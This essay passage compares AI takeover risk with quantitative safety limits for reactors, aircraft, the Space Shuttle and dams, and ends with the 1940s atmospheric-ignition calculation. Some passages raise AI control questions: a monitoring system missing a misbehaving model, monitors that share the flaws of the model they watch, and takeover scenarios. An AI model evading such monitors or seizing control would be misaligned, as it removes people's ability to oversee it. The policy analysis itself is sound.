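Many industry commenters had preferred 1%. The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry about it. It added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Guidance the NRC endorsed in 2020 expresses the two objectives as yearly risks of one in 2 million for prompt death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

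These health objectives are awkward to apply to a particular reactor because the result depends on the weather, the local population and how quickly people evacuate. The NRC therefore uses simpler substitutes. In 1990 the commission endorsed one of them as a benchmark, a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 a year. In 1997 its staff proposed another, a frequency of one in 100,000 a year for a large early release, meaning a serious escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

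The three figures fit together as follows. If one in ten cases of core damage leads to a large early release, and such a release kills one in 20 people within a mile, the yearly risk of death for someone living there is

0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0000005

or one in 2 million, exactly the health objective. The one in 20 is the value that makes the figures agree, rather than a prediction for any particular plant.

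The NRC also proposed in 1986 that a large release of any kind should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Its staff spent several years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to support.

In 1990 the NRC decided that risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. That decision contradicts *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, in which Behrens and Özcan describe the American figures for core damage and large releases as levels that operators have to demonstrate. The commission compares the calculated results with its goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, but each plant's licence depends mainly on compliance with the regulations. An American reactor with a calculated core damage frequency slightly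 above one in 10,000 would not automatically have to close.

The health objectives also leave out some of the worst effects of an accident. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused no early deaths from radiation but forced about 150,000 people from their homes. NRC staff later asked the commission whether to consider a policy on property damage outside a plant, and it chose only to update its guidance on weighing costs and benefits. A limit on deaths from AI would similarly fail to cover a takeover that left everyone alive but permanently without control.

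Britain kept the idea of two levels. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the government's safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and the Health and Safety Executive (1988) did so. The upper and lower levels for people living near a nuclear site are Britain's usual one in 10,000 and one in a million a year. Even when the risk is below the lower level, the operator should make improvements that are cheap and easy.

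Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* explains that British inspectors now treat the upper level as a target, except where the law sets a fixed limit, and have renamed it from the Basic Safety Limit to the Basic Safety Level. They call the lower level the Basic Safety Objective. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results* compares the calculated risks of a proposed reactor with these objectives, as part of the company's case that it had reduced the risk far enough. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has since drafted a new edition of the principles for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

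### American changes since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The agency's largest proposal so far, from July 2026, is 553 pages long and would change 17 parts of the licensing system, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

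The measures that Power Magazine describes would give risk calculations a larger role without changing the 1986 goals. Operators could use the frequencies of core damage and large early releases to show that a plant change was minor enough to make without the NRC's prior approval. Applicants could also propose alternatives to some fixed limits on temperature, pressure or radiation dose.

The NRC has already gone further in Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors that it completed in 2026. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and the levels they intend to meet, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC still has to find the measures acceptable, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). This resembles how AI companies write their own safety thresholds, except that a reactor can't operate until a regulator has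 agreed.

The NRC also wants to stop requiring operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard similar to Britain's ALARP. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same. The agency would still assume that any extra dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. But operators would no longer have to minimise a worker's dose once it was below the limit of 5 rem a year. They could reject further protection as too expensive. One example of a reasonable cost is $5,200 per person-rem avoided.

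The NRC argues that many operators have interpreted the standard as "as low as possible" and spent heavily for little benefit. Critics say the change has no scientific basis. The proposal would make the dose limit more important, because operators would have less obligation to reduce doses further below it. The proposal concerns radiation doses rather than the probability of a meltdown, so it doesn't change the benchmark of one in 10,000.

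The NRC is also changing the role of the independent expert committee that has long advised it on reactor hazards. Under a rule the agency announced in November 2026, the committee will concentrate on new types of reactor and other matters important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC says this will speed up licensing and make better use of the experts' time. The committee will also pay less attention to familiar designs, although the reactor that melted down at Three Mile Island had a design that was familiar at the time.

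### Meltdowns and the Space Shuttle

Five large power reactors have suffered a severe meltdown: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so about one has melted down per 4,000 reactor-years. This is two and a half times the benchmark of one in 10,000. (A few early reactors also had smaller fuel melts, which would raise the rate.)

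A tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima by knocking out the reactors' backup power. If they count as one accident, the rate is about one per 6,700 reactor-years. At the benchmark rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, and three or more about a third of the time. So the record doesn't prove that the world's reactors have missed the benchmark. But if the true rate had been one per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about one in 900.

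Companies have nevertheless calculated risks of one in 100,000 or less for newer designs, and according to the NRC's history, the estimated risks of new reactors are at most a tenth of those of existing ones. These estimates may well be right, because the designers had decades of experience. However, regulators approve a new design many years before it has run long enough to test such a figure.

The calculations can also vary for reasons that have little to do with safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same design and owner. Watts Bar's original calculation put the probability of an accident there at about 13 times that at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two.

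The two estimates that Price cites for the Space Shuttle differed much more. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a launch at one in 100,000, while its engineers put it at one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman collected such estimates while serving on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. He pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

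The engineers' figure was closer to the record of earlier rockets. Feynman cited nearly 2,900 launches, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 24. He thought that great care might bring the risk below one in 100, but that one in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA's managers had based their estimate partly on the requirement that a shuttle carrying people be extremely reliable.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39% if the engineers had been.

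The managers also misread warning signs. On earlier flights, hot gas had burned partway through the type of rubber seal that later failed on Challenger. One seal had burned a third of the way through, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to burn at all, so the damage showed that nobody understood what was happening.

A low risk estimate can therefore be less trustworthy than a high one. In this case, the people who worked most closely with the hardware gave the higher estimate, and the organisation needed the lower one to justify its launch schedule. A low estimate from an AI company would need outside checking for the same reason.

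### What a limit certifies, and what AI development has

No test could directly confirm that a new airliner meets its limit. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure, which would take all the world's airlines together more than 30 years. Confirming the reactor benchmark with the same confidence would take 30,000 reactor-years, more than all nuclear power reactors have run so far. For a takeover risk of one in 10,000 a year, it would take 30,000 years without a takeover.

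Regulators therefore base approval on an argument that the design is safe. The manufacturer lists the ways its design could fail, explains why each is unlikely or harmless, and supports this with tests, calculations and experience. People outside the company examine the argument and can refuse approval if it is weak. This process can miss a fatal mistake, as it did with the 737 MAX. But it makes the company state its assumptions in advance, so investigators can find the false one after an accident.

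AI development has parts of such a process. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and some have set capability thresholds. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine. In those four industries, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that their products meet that standard, and inspectors check them repeatedly. At the time of their comparison, AI companies mostly governed themselves under voluntary commitments. Outside checks have increased since then, but AI developers still have no counterpart to the FAA's scale, which sets in advance how unlikely each kind of failure has to be.

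Regulators could apply one aviation rule to AI even if nobody can estimate the risk of a takeover. They could require developers to assume that any single safeguard will fail and to show that the others would still prevent a catastrophe. For example, a company that relies on a monitoring system to catch a misbehaving model would have to explain what would happen if the system missed it.

The safeguards would also have to be independent, so that a single event, such as a flood that disables two backup generators, could not defeat them all. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for such shared causes, including design errors and maintenance mistakes. If an AI company used one copy of a model to monitor another, both could have the same flaw, and a second such monitor might add little protection.

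Past experience would be harder to apply to AI. The FAA lets a manufacturer cite the record of similar equipment on other planes if it can show the record is relevant. A hydraulic pump does much the same job on a new plane as on an old one, but AI companies build each new generation of models to do things that earlier ones couldn't. Years of safely using models that were unable to take over would be weak evidence that a model capable of takeover is safe.

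Companies can still learn from less serious failures, but only if the right people hear about them. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They corrected the mistake in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning didn't reach the operators of Three Mile Island, who had a reactor from the same company. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island too, and the operators made the same mistake.

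## How dam safety limits tighten as the possible death toll rises

The aviation limit of one in a billion is the same for a plane with 100 seats as for one with 500. Dam safety limits depend on how many people a failure would kill, because one dam may stand above a few farms and another above a city. Many dams were built before the limits existed, and a dam whose risk exceeds them usually keeps operating while its owner works out how to repair it.

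### Reading an F–N curve

An F–N curve has the death toll, N, on its horizontal axis and F, the yearly probability of an accident that kills N or more people, on its vertical axis. Both axes go up in powers of ten because death tolls and probabilities vary so widely.

Suppose a dam can fail in two ways. A daytime flood has a one in 50,000 chance each year of causing a breach that would kill 20 people. A night-time earthquake has a one in a million chance each year of causing a breach that would kill 300. The yearly chance of 20 or more deaths is the sum of the two, or 21 in a million. The chance of 100 or more deaths is one in a million, because only the earthquake would kill that many.

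Regulators draw their limit as a line on the same graph, and the dam's curve has to stay below it. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), which runs many of the country's dams, sets its line in *ER 1110-2-1156* (2014). At N = 100, the line is at F = 1 in 100,000, so a dam should have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 100 or more people. The dam in the example passes at that point because its risk is a tenth of the limit.

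### The Bureau of Reclamation's chart

Another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, is responsible for 360 of the more hazardous dams and dikes in the western United States. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) uses two measures of risk. The annual failure probability is the chance that the dam breaches in a given year. The annualised life loss is the expected deaths per year. If a dam can fail in several ways, engineers multiply the probability of each by its death toll and add the results. For the dam in the example, this gives

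(0.00002 × 20) + (0.000001 × 300) = 0.0007

expected deaths a year.

The bureau's chart plots the probability of failure against the number of deaths. Its guideline is one line with three parts:

- Up to 10 deaths, the line is flat at a failure probability of one in 10,000 a year.
- Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, it slopes down so that the annualised life loss stays at 0.001, or an average of one death every thousand years.
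- Above 1,000 deaths, it is flat again at one in a million a year.

The bureau justifies the first part by comparing it with the ordinary risk of dying. About 0.9% of Americans died in 2019, which is 90 times one in 10,000. Living below a dam that just meets the guideline would add only about 1% to an average person's yearly risk of death. But the average includes the old and the sick. The same dam could add a seventh to the yearly risk of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07%.

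### What the slope means

A sloping limit has the general form

F = C / N^*a*

where C is a constant and *a* sets how quickly the limit tightens. On the graph this is a straight line with a slope of −*a*. When the slope is −1, F × N always equals C, so expected deaths stay the same. A one in 10,000 chance of killing 10 people, a one in 100,000 chance of killing 100 and a one in a million chance of killing 1,000 all come to 0.001 expected deaths a year.

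With a slope of −2, a disaster ten times larger must be 100 times less likely. If the limit for 10 deaths were still one in 10,000, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be one in 100 million, which is 100 times stricter than the bureau's limit.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), part of a manual it shares with USACE, explains the downward slope by saying that society is more averse to deaths that happen together. More than 100 people may die on American roads in a day without most of the country hearing about it, whereas a plane crash that killed as many would be international news. With a slope of −1, however, one flood that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 floods that kill one person each, so only a steeper line gives large disasters the extra weight that this aversion implies.

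The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) used a steeper line in its 1994 interim criteria, which were based on a proposal for the nuclear industry. The limit tightened faster and faster as the death toll rose. ANCOLD later replaced these criteria with a slope of −1. One argument for a steeper line is that a flood large enough to destroy a town also destroys the institutions that would help survivors recover. But a steeper line also shifts money from people who live below small dams to people who live below large ones, even though each person has just as much to lose.

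A slope of −1 holds expected deaths constant only if each dam has a single possible death toll. Suppose a dam has a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year and its F–N curve runs exactly along USACE's line from 10 deaths to 1,000. Its expected deaths would be about 0.0056 a year, because it is at the limit for small, medium and large disasters at once. This dam would exceed USACE's separate limit of 0.001 on annualised life loss (expected deaths a year).

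### Where the lines stop

The table compares the highest yearly failure probability allowed under three sets of guidelines for an existing dam with a single possible death toll. The ANCOLD figures are from the 2003 edition of its guidelines.

| Deaths if the dam fails | Bureau of Reclamation, 2022 | USACE, 2014 | ANCOLD, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
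| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million, plus an official review | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million, plus an official review | 1 in 100,000 |

All three limits tighten at the same rate up to 100 deaths, where ANCOLD's line becomes flat. The American lines keep falling until 1,000 deaths, then flatten too. Once a line is flat, the expected deaths it allows grow with the size of the disaster. The Bureau of Reclamation's guideline and ANCOLD's both allow 0.001 expected deaths a year for a dam that could kill 10 people. For a dam that could kill 10,000, Reclamation's allows 0.01 and ANCOLD's allows 0.1.

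The reasons are practical. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's 2019 manual, ANCOLD considered one in 100,000 the lowest risk that owners of existing dams could realistically assure. Builders had used very poor technology for some old dams, and if the line had kept falling, the only alternative would have been to abandon them. ANCOLD also thought that bringing every existing dam down to lower levels would probably cost an unrealistic amount. Its limits for new dams were ten times stricter. (ANCOLD published a new edition in 2022, and the Australian state of Victoria has used it to update DEECA's *Guidance Note on Dam Safety Management*.)

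The Bureau of Reclamation gives a similar reason for its own flat section. Without it, dams with less than a one-in-a-million chance of failure would compete for repair money with dams that are much more likely to fail and often easier to fix.

Beyond these points, the agencies rely more on judgment. USACE's headquarters reviews the benefits and risks of any dam whose failure could kill 1,000 or more people. It checks how reliable the risk estimate is and expects the dam to comply fully with USACE's essential engineering standards. In "extraordinary circumstances", it can tolerate a risk above the limit because of the dam's special benefits to society. *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016), from FERC, the federal regulator of privately and locally owned hydropower dams, describes a similar review. The Bureau of Reclamation also used to have a special zone for such dams. It now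 expects engineers to look for reasonable improvements at every dam, and to look harder the more people a failure could kill.

None of the three sets a death toll that would be unacceptable however unlikely it was. Such a limit would be a vertical line on the chart. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's manual, the Bureau and USACE chose not to draw one because it might force them to close extremely valuable dams. Russell's suggested limit of zero risk for human extinction would be a vertical line at eight billion deaths, far to the right of anything on these charts.

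### A dam above 1,000 people

Historically, dam failures have usually killed only a few percent or less of the people in the flooded area. The Bureau of Reclamation estimates how many people a failure would kill mainly from how violent the flood would be and how much warning people would get, using records of about 60 past floods.

Suppose a dam has a one in 50,000 chance of failing each year and 1,000 people live below it. If residents get enough warning that only 2% of them, or 20 people, would die, the expected deaths are 0.00002 × 20 = 0.0004 a year, well under the guideline of 0.001. If a night-time failure would kill all 1,000, the expected deaths are 0.02 a year, 20 times the guideline. To comply, the owner would have to reduce the chance of failure to one in a million a year.

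Even in the second case, each resident's risk is only one in 50,000 a year, a fifth of the usual limit of one in 10,000. The dam meets that limit but is still too dangerous for the town as a whole. The owner could strengthen the dam, or improve the warning system so that fewer people would die if the dam failed.

### Estimates and the failure record

Dam engineers rely on judgment more than their precise limits suggest. As in a reactor assessment, they break a possible failure into steps and multiply the probabilities. For example, water seeps through cracked rock and carries soil away, the gap widens, and nobody manages to stop the erosion. For each step, experts start from even odds or from how often the same thing has happened at other dams, then adjust for what they know about the dam they are assessing.

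This is much like the five-step calculation for an AI takeover, except that dam engineers have records of similar incidents and can drill into the ground to settle a disagreement. The Bureau of Reclamation says an error of a factor of two or three should have little effect on its decisions, because it uses the estimates alongside other evidence to decide which dams need attention first. FERC calls them "little more than index values". Takeover estimates differ by factors of hundreds or more, so they are a poor guide even for rough decisions like these.

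The historical record is close to the basic guideline of one failure per 10,000 dam-years. Two American studies from the 1980s, cited in the Bureau of Reclamation's manual, found overall rates of 1.4 and 2.6 failures per 10,000 dam-years. One of the studies found a rate of 1.1 for dams that had survived their first five years, and later research put that rate at about 0.8. The early totals include dams that no engineer designed, and small earth dams in the eastern states strongly influenced the first study's average. The record therefore doesn't show that large modern dams fail more often than the guideline allows.

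The Bureau of Reclamation's record doesn't show that its dams meet the stricter limits either. A rate of 1.4 failures per 10,000 dam-years would be 14 times the limit for a dam that could kill 100 people and 140 times the limit for one that could kill 1,000. The Bureau would have to run all 360 of its dams for more than 8,000 years without a failure to be 95% confident that they fail less than once in a million dam-years.

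New dams are the most likely to fail. The bureau's own Teton Dam, in Idaho, collapsed in 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time. A late design change had placed easily eroded soil against open cracks in the rock. The new design used an unusual kind of trench, but the trench looked like one the bureau had used many times, so the designers did not immediately recognise the danger.

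Failure rates also leave out accidents in which the dam holds. In 2017, Oroville Dam in California did not breach, but damage to its spillways forced more than 180,000 people to evacuate, and rebuilding cost over $1 billion. The Bureau of Reclamation has since begun to assess incidents like this separately, mainly by their economic cost.

### When an existing dam exceeds the limit

USACE has screened all its dams and sorts them into five classes by urgency. Dams in the most urgent class go through a faster process, while the others may wait for a detailed study, then a repair plan, then construction money. While a dam is in one of the three most urgent classes, USACE does not let anyone raise its normal water level to store more water for sale.

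In the meantime, owners take interim measures, which the Bureau of Reclamation lists roughly in order of cost. The cheapest include informing the public, rehearsing the emergency plan and monitoring the dam more closely. Temporary repairs cost more, and the last resort is usually to keep the reservoir lower. Interim measures need not bring the risk below the guideline. For permanent repairs, though, the bureau has generally aimed for a tenth of the guideline, because more people may move in downstream and later studies may find that floods or earthquakes are more likely than it thought.

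Wolf Creek Dam in Kentucky went through this process after USACE found that water was seeping through the limestone beneath it. In 2007 USACE lowered the lake to about 40 feet below its usual summer level. It then built a new wall deep into the foundation, finishing in 2013 at a total cost of about $594 million. For those six years, people lived downstream of a dam that USACE considered one of its most dangerous, although the lower water made a failure less likely.

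Under the USACE and FERC guidelines, an owner first has to bring the risk down to the limit whatever the cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. ALARP, the duty to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, then determines how much further to go. People sometimes also use the term for the temporary tolerance of a risk above the limit, but that risk continues because repairs take time, and the owner can't use ALARP to make it permanent.

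FERC explains how an owner can test whether a further improvement is worth making. Suppose a dam's risk is just below the limit, and an improvement would prevent 0.0008 expected deaths a year for 50 years, or 0.04 in total. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the benefit is $400,000. Under the Australian guidance that FERC cites, an improvement at this level of risk is poorly justified only if it costs more than ten times its benefit, so the owner should consider spending up to $4 million. For a dam with a hundredth of that risk, the multiple falls to about three.

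FERC doesn't require a particular multiple, but it strongly recommends that owners calculate one for each option. It doesn't accept lack of money as a reason to leave a risk in place, though it may give an owner more time.

### Whether this is a precedent for minimal AI safety plans

Greenblatt's weaker plans and the AI2040 roadmap would also reduce a risk without bringing it below any industrial limit. Their supporters could argue that dam owners do the same. In both cases, resources are limited, the measures that help most come first, and the public has to live with a high risk for a while.

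The closest parallel to AI development is the Bureau of Reclamation's policy on taking over other people's dams. The Bureau normally wants a dam's risk to be below the guideline before accepting it. But it may accept a riskier dam if the current owner can't maintain it and refusing would leave the public in greater danger. AI companies make much the same argument when they say that a careful developer should stay ahead of careless ones.

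However, an existing dam is already a hazard, whatever the bureau decides. A company that trains a more capable model adds a new hazard, and dam agencies are stricter about new hazards. The Bureau of Reclamation wants new dams to be comfortably below its guideline. It also treats many risks during construction as voluntary, so a low risk estimate alone doesn't show that the builders have taken enough precautions. Existing AI models are the equivalent of old dams, but Hubinger's warning is mainly about future models.

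An AI company could do the equivalent of lowering the reservoir by holding back its most capable systems, or by no longer making them more capable, until safety research caught up. Greenblatt's Plan C includes something like this, but only for the two to nine months of the company's lead over its competitors, whereas USACE kept the water low at Wolf Creek for years.

Draining a dam can also hurt some of the people the dam endangers, because they may depend on it for water, electricity and protection from ordinary floods. Bostrom would say that stopping AI would similarly hurt people, since some would die of diseases it might have cured. But a dam already provides its benefits, mostly to the surrounding region, while an AI takeover would affect people everywhere, including those who had gained nothing from AI.

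Dam engineers also know how to make most repairs. The work may wait years for funding, but afterward they can measure whether leakage has fallen. The AI2040 roadmap offers no comparable assurance, since its plan may well end in a takeover.

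## The atmospheric-ignition calculation before the first nuclear test

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the whole Earth. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and dams could learn from earlier accidents, but this disaster would have left nobody alive to learn from it. The physicists were able to answer the question with a calculation, and some people now want AI companies to calculate the risk of an AI takeover.

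### The question in 1942

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to assess whether an atomic bomb was possible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those who came. According to the traditional account, the group settled the main question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. In the proposed design, an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy.

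Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei also release energy if they fuse. They normally don't fuse, because both are positively charged and repel each other, but at a high enough temperature they collide so fast that some do. If the bomb made one patch of air that hot, the energy from fusion might heat the next patch, and so on through the whole atmosphere.

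In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan quotes Bethe's account of what followed. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could fuse and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, dates the visit to Compton to July 1943, but Bethe placed these events in 1942, which fits the date of the Berkeley meeting. Konopinski later studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos.

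By the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, the danger had become a joke. Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate and associate director of the laboratory, offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, disapproved at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021). The flash lasted longer than James Conant, a senior science administrator, had expected, and he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

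### The report of August 1946

The only detailed version of the calculation now available is a report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, dated August 1946, 13 months after the test. It remained secret until 1973. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but only references to it have been found. Historians therefore know the wartime calculation only from the later report and from what the physicists remembered.

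In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". But he was trying to show that a hydrogen bomb would be safe in this respect, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look larger.

The report compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation carries it away. A reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, so any value above one means the reaction dies out.

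They calculated the gain for each nitrogen nucleus as

½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume of air, and *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other. The cross section, *σ*, is the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all collisions at a given temperature. Each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times what an atom releases when it burns chemically. The factor of one half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

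The air loses energy mainly through radiation from its electrons. Air this hot is a mixture of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, which radiate whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that nearly all of it escapes.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure.

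| Uncertain point | Assumption in the report | More realistic picture |
|---|---|---|
| How often colliding nuclei fuse | Every direct hit causes fusion, which gives a cross section of 2 barns | Later measurements suggest less than 1 barn |
| Energy from each fusion | Always 17.7 MeV | Many fusions release less |
| Where that energy goes | It all heats the air on the spot | Fast particles carry some of it tens of metres away |

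(A barn is a unit of area that nuclear physicists use for cross sections.)

Even on these assumptions, the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. At lower temperatures, the losses were thousands of times greater than the gains. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). At that temperature, each nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV every millionth of a second and lose about 2.1 MeV. If the true cross section is at most half of what the physicists assumed, the minimum safety factor is at least 3.2.

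A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin for the survival of life on Earth, and the physicists called the shrinking factor disquieting, but no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The helium nuclei that this reaction creates travel about 57 metres, so a ball of hot air with a smaller radius would lose much of their energy to its surroundings. Just heating the nuclei in a ball of that radius to 10 MeV would take nearly a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. The physicists estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air in this way, so the bomb was too weak by a factor of nearly 100 million.

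They also considered a reaction that turns nitrogen into carbon and oxygen. These heavier nuclei stop sooner, so a ball about 7 metres in radius would be large enough. Heating it would still take more than 1,000 times the total energy of the Trinity bomb, and the reaction releases less energy, so its safety factor is higher.

The report's summary, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds a further reason. A bomb powerful enough would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, the ball of hot air would be so large that escaping radiation would hit more electrons and take energy from them, cooling the air faster and making a chain reaction impossible.

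The physicists were more cautious on the last page. They wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But they could not exclude the "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they considered further work highly desirable.

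### What Compton said about three in a million

The report contains no probability of ignition and nothing from which anyone could calculate one. The figure of three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, after interviewing Compton. According to Buck, Compton said he would not have proceeded if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in one million. Buck added that the calculated figure was "slightly less". AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reproduces the passage.

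Compton's risk limit was therefore three in a million. Many later accounts present it as an estimate of the risk and also get the number wrong. Horgan gives it as "slightly less" than one in three million, as does the Guardian article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. One in three million is a ninth of three in a million, so these accounts make Compton seem considerably more cautious than Buck did.

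Bethe rejected the whole story in 1976, writing that there had never been a probability of slightly less than three in a million, because ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus adds that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat passages from Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

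The physicist Adrian Kent thinks Compton probably did say it. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that Compton could easily have corrected a misunderstanding, and had good reason to, since the article made him look willing to gamble with the future of humanity. As far as Kent knows, Compton never issued a correction, though he lived for three years after it was published and was still giving lectures in the month before he died.

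Kent also asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, through an intermediary. This time Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large. Bethe thus allowed that the number could have been Compton's, and Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced it. Bethe had told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's more thorough ones. Compton may have sincerely believed that a small risk remained after the physicists who did the calculations had dismissed it.

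Silence is weak evidence, because people leave many newspaper errors uncorrected. Still, Kent's account seems more likely than Buck inventing a precise figure and Compton letting it stand. If Kent is right, Compton, who had authority over the project, named the highest risk to all of humanity that he would take, even in a war against Nazi Germany. Compton also told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that would rule out even a three-in-a-million risk, or about 7,000 expected deaths among the people then alive.

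### Doubts after the war

In March 1946, the US Navy was preparing to explode an atomic bomb underwater in the Pacific. Percy Bridgman, who would win the Nobel Prize in physics later that year, wrote to Bethe that he worried the explosion might ignite the sea. Bridgman was an expert on high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He objected to the form of the argument, writing that not even the best mind has "imagination enough to envisage" what might happen far outside previous experience. The case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

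He was more worried about public trust than about the sea catching fire. He thought people might turn against science altogether if they later learned that physicists had relied on a flimsy argument. Someone forwarded his letter to Groves, but it is unclear whether it changed anything. The written report followed five months later, perhaps partly in response.

The same month, Bethe published a simpler argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (since put online by the *Bulletin* as Bethe 2020). The air or water around an exploding bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which he put at about 20 million degrees. Fusion is slow even in stars, so it must be slower still around a bomb. This argument doesn't depend on the cross section of nitrogen or on how fast hot air loses energy.

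The radiation physicist H.C. Dudley raised the question again in the same magazine in 1975, warning of an "ultimate catastrophe" and asking for someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe and others dismissed the warning. But two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a new analysis in 1979. They concluded that no explosion could start a self-spreading nuclear reaction in the Earth's atmosphere or oceans "under any circumstances".

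Weaver and Wood also calculated, 34 years after the test, that an ocean could ignite only if it had 20 times as much deuterium as real seawater and the bomb yielded 20 million megatons, about 800 million times as much as Trinity. These figures make their result more convincing than a bare statement that ignition is impossible, because they show how far the Earth is from those conditions.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

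Bridgman had noticed a general problem with very small risks. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula from basic probability theory:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. Experts publish P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, but usually leave out P(X|¬A), the probability of the disaster if it is flawed.

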